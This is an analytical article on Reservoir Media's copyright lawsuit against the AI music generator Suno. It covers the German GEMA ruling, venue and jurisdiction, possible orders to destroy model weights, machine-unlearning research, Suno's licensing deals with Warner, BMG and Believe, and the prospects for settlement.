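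The judges also ruled on Suno's training in the United States under American law. They researched that law themselves, declined to hear an expert, and found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno. They treated the bypassing of YouTube's cipher as evidence of bad faith.

Reservoir can cite this reasoning, but it probably won't influence Lin much. The German judges relied heavily on outputs that closely resembled the six songs, and Reservoir doesn't appear to claim that Suno's outputs infringe. The judges also had no American appeals court ruling on generative AI to follow. Reservoir couldn't have sued in Munich over training in America, because only collecting societies can bring such claims there, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.

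Suno's admissions in the case may be more useful to Reservoir. The German broadcaster DW reported that Suno admits it trained on the six songs, so Suno has been able to say whether particular songs were in its training data. Reservoir will want to know the same about its 1,050 songs.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs without consent, disclose how it has used them since 1 July 2023, and pay damages. It had not set the amount, and Suno could still appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. In Germany, a party normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full judgment. The full text was available by 13 August, so the deadline has probably passed. If so, the judgment is final unless Suno appealed, and published accounts don't show whether it did. OpenAI has appealed a separate ruling that GEMA won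 against it in November 2025.

Suno also faces claims from Koda, the Danish collecting society, and SOCAN in Canada.

### Reservoir's docket

Suno may still have time to respond to the complaint. If Reservoir had formally delivered the complaint on the day it sued, Suno would have had until 11 November. If Suno agreed to waive formal delivery, its deadline would be 21 December at the earliest. The two sides can also agree to extend this deadline without asking the judge.

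Lin normally has to set a timetable within 90 days of delivery or 60 days of Suno's first appearance in the case, whichever comes first, so it will probably come in early 2027.

The San Francisco court treats cases as related when they involve much the same parties or events, and when separate judges would duplicate work or might reach conflicting results. Related cases remain separate, so Reservoir keeps its own complaint and list of songs. But Lin can coordinate discovery, for example by having Suno's engineers testify once for several plaintiffs.

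In August, Round Hill and Anthropic argued about whether Round Hill's suit against Anthropic should be grouped with other music suits against Anthropic or with Round Hill's suit against Suno, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic and Round Hill Music skirmish of which set of cases* (2026). For Reservoir, grouping by defendant makes more sense. Evidence about how Suno downloaded songs from YouTube is relevant to every publisher suing Suno, but it has little bearing on how Anthropic collected lyrics.

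Suno could ask Lin for the same kind of pause it wants from Saylor, but Reservoir could object that a ruling about recordings wouldn't settle its case. If Lin agreed to wait for a fair use ruling in Massachusetts, Reservoir's case would probably be on hold until at least the second half of 2027.

### Is California the right place to sue?

Suno is a Delaware company based in Massachusetts, so it would have little basis to object to being sued in either state. A plaintiff who sues in another state has to show that the case is connected to that state. Published accounts don't show that Suno has objected to being sued in California, but it has grounds to try.

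A copyright owner may sue in any federal district where the defendant "resides or may be found". In *Brayton Purcell v. Recordon & Recordon* (2010), the Ninth Circuit read this to cover any district whose court would have power over the defendant if the district were a separate state. Reservoir would therefore have to show that Suno directed activities at northern California and that the claims arise from or relate to them.

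Suno's subscription sales are a weak link to California on their own, because Reservoir is suing over copying for training. YouTube is a stronger link, because its headquarters are in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and Suno admits taking audio from the site. The strongest may be Gerencia's allegation that Suno trained on Oracle's servers, because Oracle has machines in San Jose. If Suno copied Reservoir's songs there, some of the alleged infringement took place in the district. Gerencia lists several other possible locations, so Reservoir would need records showing which ones Suno used.

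A recent Ninth Circuit ruling also helps Reservoir. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the court let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company in California for allegedly taking data from his phone, even though the company treated customers the same everywhere. But Briskin and his phone were in California, while Reservoir is a New York company.

Other plaintiffs give different reasons for their choice of court. The Illinois musicians say Suno collected the voiceprints of people in their state. Poseidon says Suno splits its headquarters between New York and Cambridge, and lists Suno's principal place of business as an address on West 38th Street in Manhattan. The Illinois complaint lists an address on Dunster Street in Cambridge. Under *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), a company has only one principal place of business, normally where its senior managers direct it, so at least one complaint must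 be wrong unless Suno moved between the two filings.

Even if the California court has jurisdiction, Suno could ask Lin to transfer the case to Massachusetts for the convenience of the parties and witnesses. Many of Suno's employees presumably work there, and Saylor already knows the technology. Judges usually respect a plaintiff's choice of court, but they give it less weight when the plaintiff sues away from home. Reservoir's best response is that Lin already has four similar cases, although Suno could ask her to transfer all five.

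If the case moved to Massachusetts, the judge would follow the federal appeals court in Boston instead of the Ninth Circuit. *Disney v. VidAngel*, Reservoir's best appellate precedent on circumvention, would no longer be binding, but neither would the Ninth Circuit's demanding rulings on song credits, including *Stevens v. CoreLogic* and the September decision for GitHub. Reservoir would probably still prefer to stay, since its circumvention claim looks stronger than its credits claim.

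Suno must raise any objection to jurisdiction or venue in its first response to the complaint or lose the right to object. It can ask for a transfer later, but judges are less willing to move a case they have already worked on.

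## What could the case change for Suno's models and its licensing deals?

Besides money, Reservoir wants the court to order Suno to stop using Reservoir's songs, account for its training data, and give up its copies of the songs for impoundment or destruction. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026), the last request covers copies held in "model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. But Suno retired its earlier models on 9 September 2026, six weeks before Reservoir sued. An order about weights would therefore hurt Suno most if it covered v6, the model that replaced them.

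### What the court could order

If Reservoir wins, it won't automatically get an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), it would have to show that money couldn't repair the harm, that the balance of hardships favored an injunction, and that the public interest wouldn't suffer. But Reservoir argues against fair use by saying Suno could have bought a licence, and if a fee would have satisfied it, a judge may think damages are enough. Reservoir can answer that a publisher negotiating a licence can also refuse or set conditions.

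Discovery should give Reservoir much of the information it wants about Suno's training data. A final accounting could still help Reservoir find other songs from its catalogue and check that Suno had given up every copy.

Reservoir's request for destruction is based on section 503 of the Copyright Act, which lets a judge impound copies during a case and order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition" at the end. The section covers unlawful copies and the masters, moulds, negatives and other articles that could be used to make them. Reservoir could therefore argue that the model's weights are a copy of "Ring of Fire", or that they work like a master from which Suno can produce one. Either argument would need evidence that the song can be recovered from the model, so an order to destroy the ripped audio files would be much easier to get.

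Section 503 lets the judge decide whether to order a model destroyed, and a judge might hesitate to destroy one trained on tens of millions of recordings because of 1,050 songs. American companies have deleted models before. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures, but that settlement was with the Federal Trade Commission under consumer protection law. Music Business Worldwide noted that in the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but not its models.

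For now, Suno needs to keep its old weights, because they are evidence in several lawsuits.

### Are the weights a copy of the songs?

Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that stores a work in a stable form from which it can be perceived or reproduced, directly or with a machine. An MP3 file qualifies, even though it stores a song as numbers that software must turn into sound. Suno therefore can't show that its models' weights aren't copies of the songs just by arguing that weights are numbers.

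According to CMS, Suno argued in Munich that its model doesn't contain the training data, only mathematical patterns and relationships derived from it. Simple arithmetic supports this for most recordings. A model with ten billion weights of two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes. If it learned from 20 million tracks, it would have room for only about 1,000 bytes per track, enough for a small fraction of a second of audio at ordinary streaming quality.

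But a composition is much smaller than a recording. A 50-note chorus takes 100 bytes, with one byte for each note's pitch and one for its length. A model that can't store Johnny Cash's performance might still store the tune he sang. Songs may also differ greatly from the average. The weights might hold the often-recorded "Ring of Fire" but nothing recognisable of an obscure album track, so Reservoir would probably have to prove this point song by song as well. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 report, which said the answer depends on whether a model has retained substantial protected expression.

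Two judges in the San Francisco court have ruled differently on claims that an AI model is itself an adaptation of the works used to train it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed such a claim in 2023 over the use of authors' books in Meta's language models, and called the theory nonsensical. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by visual artists, Judge William Orrick let a similar claim proceed in 2024. He thought a model might contain works as mathematical representations, and that this change of form didn't defeat the claim at that early stage. The artists had alleged that the image generator could reproduce training pictures, which helps explain the different rulings.

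The Munich court went furthest against Suno. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), it accepted that a song can be present in a model if people can perceive it indirectly by running the generator. It also rejected Suno's defence under the German text and data mining exception, because copies that remain in a finished model don't serve further analysis. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs "as parameters or other data structures" inside the model, PPC Land reported. In November 2025, the same court had treated memorised lyrics in OpenAI's models as copies.

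The English High Court reached the opposite result that month in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It found no memorisation in the image model and held that the model wasn't an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal had scheduled Getty's appeal for 10 November 2026. The results differ partly because GEMA had recognisable versions of all six songs as evidence. Reservoir's complaint doesn't appear to include comparable outputs from Suno, so its request about weights has less support than its other requests.

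### Could Suno remove one catalogue?

The reliable way to remove Reservoir's songs is to take them out of the dataset and train a new model. Suno would have to find every version of each song, because the new model would learn the tune of "Both Sides Now" from any cover left in the dataset. But Suno says it built v6 from scratch, so retraining is possible for a company of its size.

Researchers have looked for ways to remove data from a trained model with less computation than full retraining, known as machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that splits the training data into sections, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove an item, a developer retrains only the model that learned from it. This works well for one song, but if Suno had split its data into 20 sections at random, Reservoir's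 1,050 songs would be spread across all of them, about 50 in each, and every model would need retraining. A developer also has to split the data this way before training.

Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight of them on language models that had learned news articles or Harry Potter books. Most methods stopped the models from repeating the text word for word, but they often damaged the models' other abilities and worked poorly for large removals or successive requests. Suno would face successive requests if several publishers won.

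The material may also remain in the weights after the model stops repeating it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that when language models were made to forget certain knowledge by methods designed to preserve their other abilities, they kept an average of 21 percent of it. Storing the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83 percent. Work on music is at an earlier stage. *No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described difficulties in making a text-to-music model forget part of its training data in preliminary experiments.

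A judge might require only a filter that blocks outputs resembling Reservoir's songs. That would protect Reservoir's market without removing anything from the model, and the phrase "reasonable disposition" in section 503 may allow it.

### Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe

Suno has already agreed to one change that resembles what Reservoir wants. It retired its earlier models as part of its settlement with Warner, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Retiring a model only stops customers from using it, so Suno may still have the weights.

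| Partner | Date announced | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Warner Music Group | 25 November 2025 | Ends Warner's lawsuit. Suno trains on music Warner selects, and artists can opt in to uses of their voices, likenesses and compositions |
| BMG | 12 August 2026 | Covers recordings and publishing, and settles claims over past use |
| Believe | 8 September 2026 | Covers music from participating artists and labels, including users of its distributor TuneCore |

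Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) points out that Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno as recently as April. Suno shares part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to pass it on, but it hasn't disclosed the rates. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that Warner and BMG say artists and songwriters will get paid, but not how much.

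The deals also changed what users may do. Under the Warner agreement, free users can play and share their songs but not download them, while paying users get a monthly download allowance and can buy more. In *A new chapter in music creation* (2025), Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, promised that Suno Studio, the company's professional tool, would keep unlimited downloads. Paying subscribers own what they generate, to the extent Suno can grant ownership. Its terms don't guarantee that any copyright exists in the output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

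Suno's licensing talks with Universal and Sony have stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide. The main obstacle to a deal with Universal may be that Suno's users can download the songs they make. Universal favors a "walled garden", where AI-made songs can't leave the service that made them. Suno's rival Udio accepted this model after settling with Universal, but Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios" instead.

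### Did unlicensed music reach v6?

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" and used no data from Universal or Sony. He says the model draws on licensed music, user data, and lessons from earlier models. The licensed music seems to have been mostly Warner's at first, since Axios and Music Business Worldwide both reported at launch that Suno was still adding BMG's.

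Nine days later, Universal and Sony sued over v6 as well. They say v6 indirectly reuses music Suno had no right to use, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026).

This could happen through user data. Suno makes two versions of every song and records which one the user prefers. A developer can train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the music generator to make songs that the second model rates highly. If the two versions came from v5, and v5 learned from ripped recordings, v6 would learn indirectly from those recordings. It would learn little about any one song this way. Each choice carries at most one bit of information and mostly shows that people like clear vocals or a strong chorus, so it would be hard to recover the melody of "Big Yellow Taxi" from such data.

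Training v6 on songs that older models had generated would carry over far more, because copied melodies in those songs would directly enter the new training data. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data consists of preferences, not uploaded audio. This doesn't quite rule out generated audio, and Begeek describes the user data as users' creations. Suno's terms allow it to train on both uploads and outputs. A third possibility is that Suno kept some supporting software from the earlier models, such as the program that compresses sound or one that labels tracks by genre. Suno's dataset lists and training logs should show which of these it did.

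v6's output provides some weak evidence about its training data. Houghton reported that the musicians suing over their identities say in their amended complaint that v6 made a trombone salsa track when they typed in Willie Colón's name. Suno says it converts artists' names into general musical descriptions, which could produce the same result without any of Colón's recordings in the training data.

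Reservoir has a more direct argument that the labels lack. Joni Mitchell released "Both Sides Now" on Reprise, a Warner label, and Madonna released "Papa Don't Preach" through Warner. If Warner handed over those recordings, Suno trained v6 on Reservoir's compositions even if every recording in the dataset was licensed. Warner can license its recordings, but not the songs that Reservoir exclusively controls. Warner chose which music to supply, so it may have left out songs whose publishers hadn't agreed. If it didn't, Suno lacked the composition rights it needed, and Reservoir could have a claim over v6 without proving any leak from the old models.

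### Did Suno plan to infringe first and settle later?

Reservoir says this was Suno's business model. The order of events fits that claim, since Suno trained on unlicensed music and attracted customers and investors before it made licensing deals. Music Business Worldwide reports that Antonio Rodriguez, the early investor who spoke of underwriting the risk of lawsuits, also said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with label deals.

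Suno had not answered Reservoir's charge by late October. Elsewhere, it has argued that training is fair use and that it therefore did nothing wrong. It has also accused Universal and Sony of anticompetitive conduct to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. Brody says the partnerships are meant to build new products with artists, and that it is wrong to think of them as a way to acquire training data.

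The order of events can't show whether Suno sincerely believed in fair use, because a company that did might have done the same things. Messages between Suno's founders from 2022 and 2023 would be better evidence. The "settle on the cheap" claim is also hard to check while the terms of the deals remain secret.

### Settlement, licence or trial

Suno can afford to settle with Reservoir. It raised $250 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion, according to The Star's *Warner Music Group settles copyright case with Suno for licensed AI music* (2025). By February, its more than two million subscribers were bringing in over $300 million a year. In June 2026 it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Even the full $186.4 million in damages would be less than half of what it raised in June, and past awards suggest the damages would be far smaller.

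Both sides might prefer a settlement to a trial. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Reservoir has an even chance of winning $20 million and each side would spend $5 million on a trial. On average, Reservoir would gain $5 million and Suno would lose $15 million, so any settlement between $5 million and $15 million would be better for both. A $10 million settlement would be less than two weeks of Suno's revenue.

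But that sum works out at about $9,500 a song, and other publishers would ask for the same. At that rate, the ten thousand works that Round Hill may add to its suit would cost Suno about $95 million. Suno therefore has a reason to fight a claim it could easily pay, or to settle and keep the price secret. It could also offer a share of future revenue instead of a large payment for the past, which would make it harder for other publishers to demand the same price per song.

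Reservoir has reasons to settle too. A fair use ruling for Suno could leave Reservoir with little or nothing on its main count, so its bargaining position is probably strongest before the court rules. Khosrowshahi supports rules that let the technology advance, which is compatible with granting a licence. Round Hill, which has the same lawyers, says it doesn't intend to settle.

Warner sued Suno in June 2024 and signed a deal with it 17 months later. BMG reached an agreement less than two weeks after the Munich judgment. Brody says more deals are "absolutely our goal", so a settlement with a licence looks more likely than a verdict. A settlement would probably let Suno keep v6 running and leave the question about weights unanswered.

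A ruling would change the price of later licences. If Suno won on fair use, it could stop paying for the right to train, though it would still need artists' consent to offer their voices. If it lost, it would need agreements with many publishers, including those that own the songs on recordings it has already licensed.
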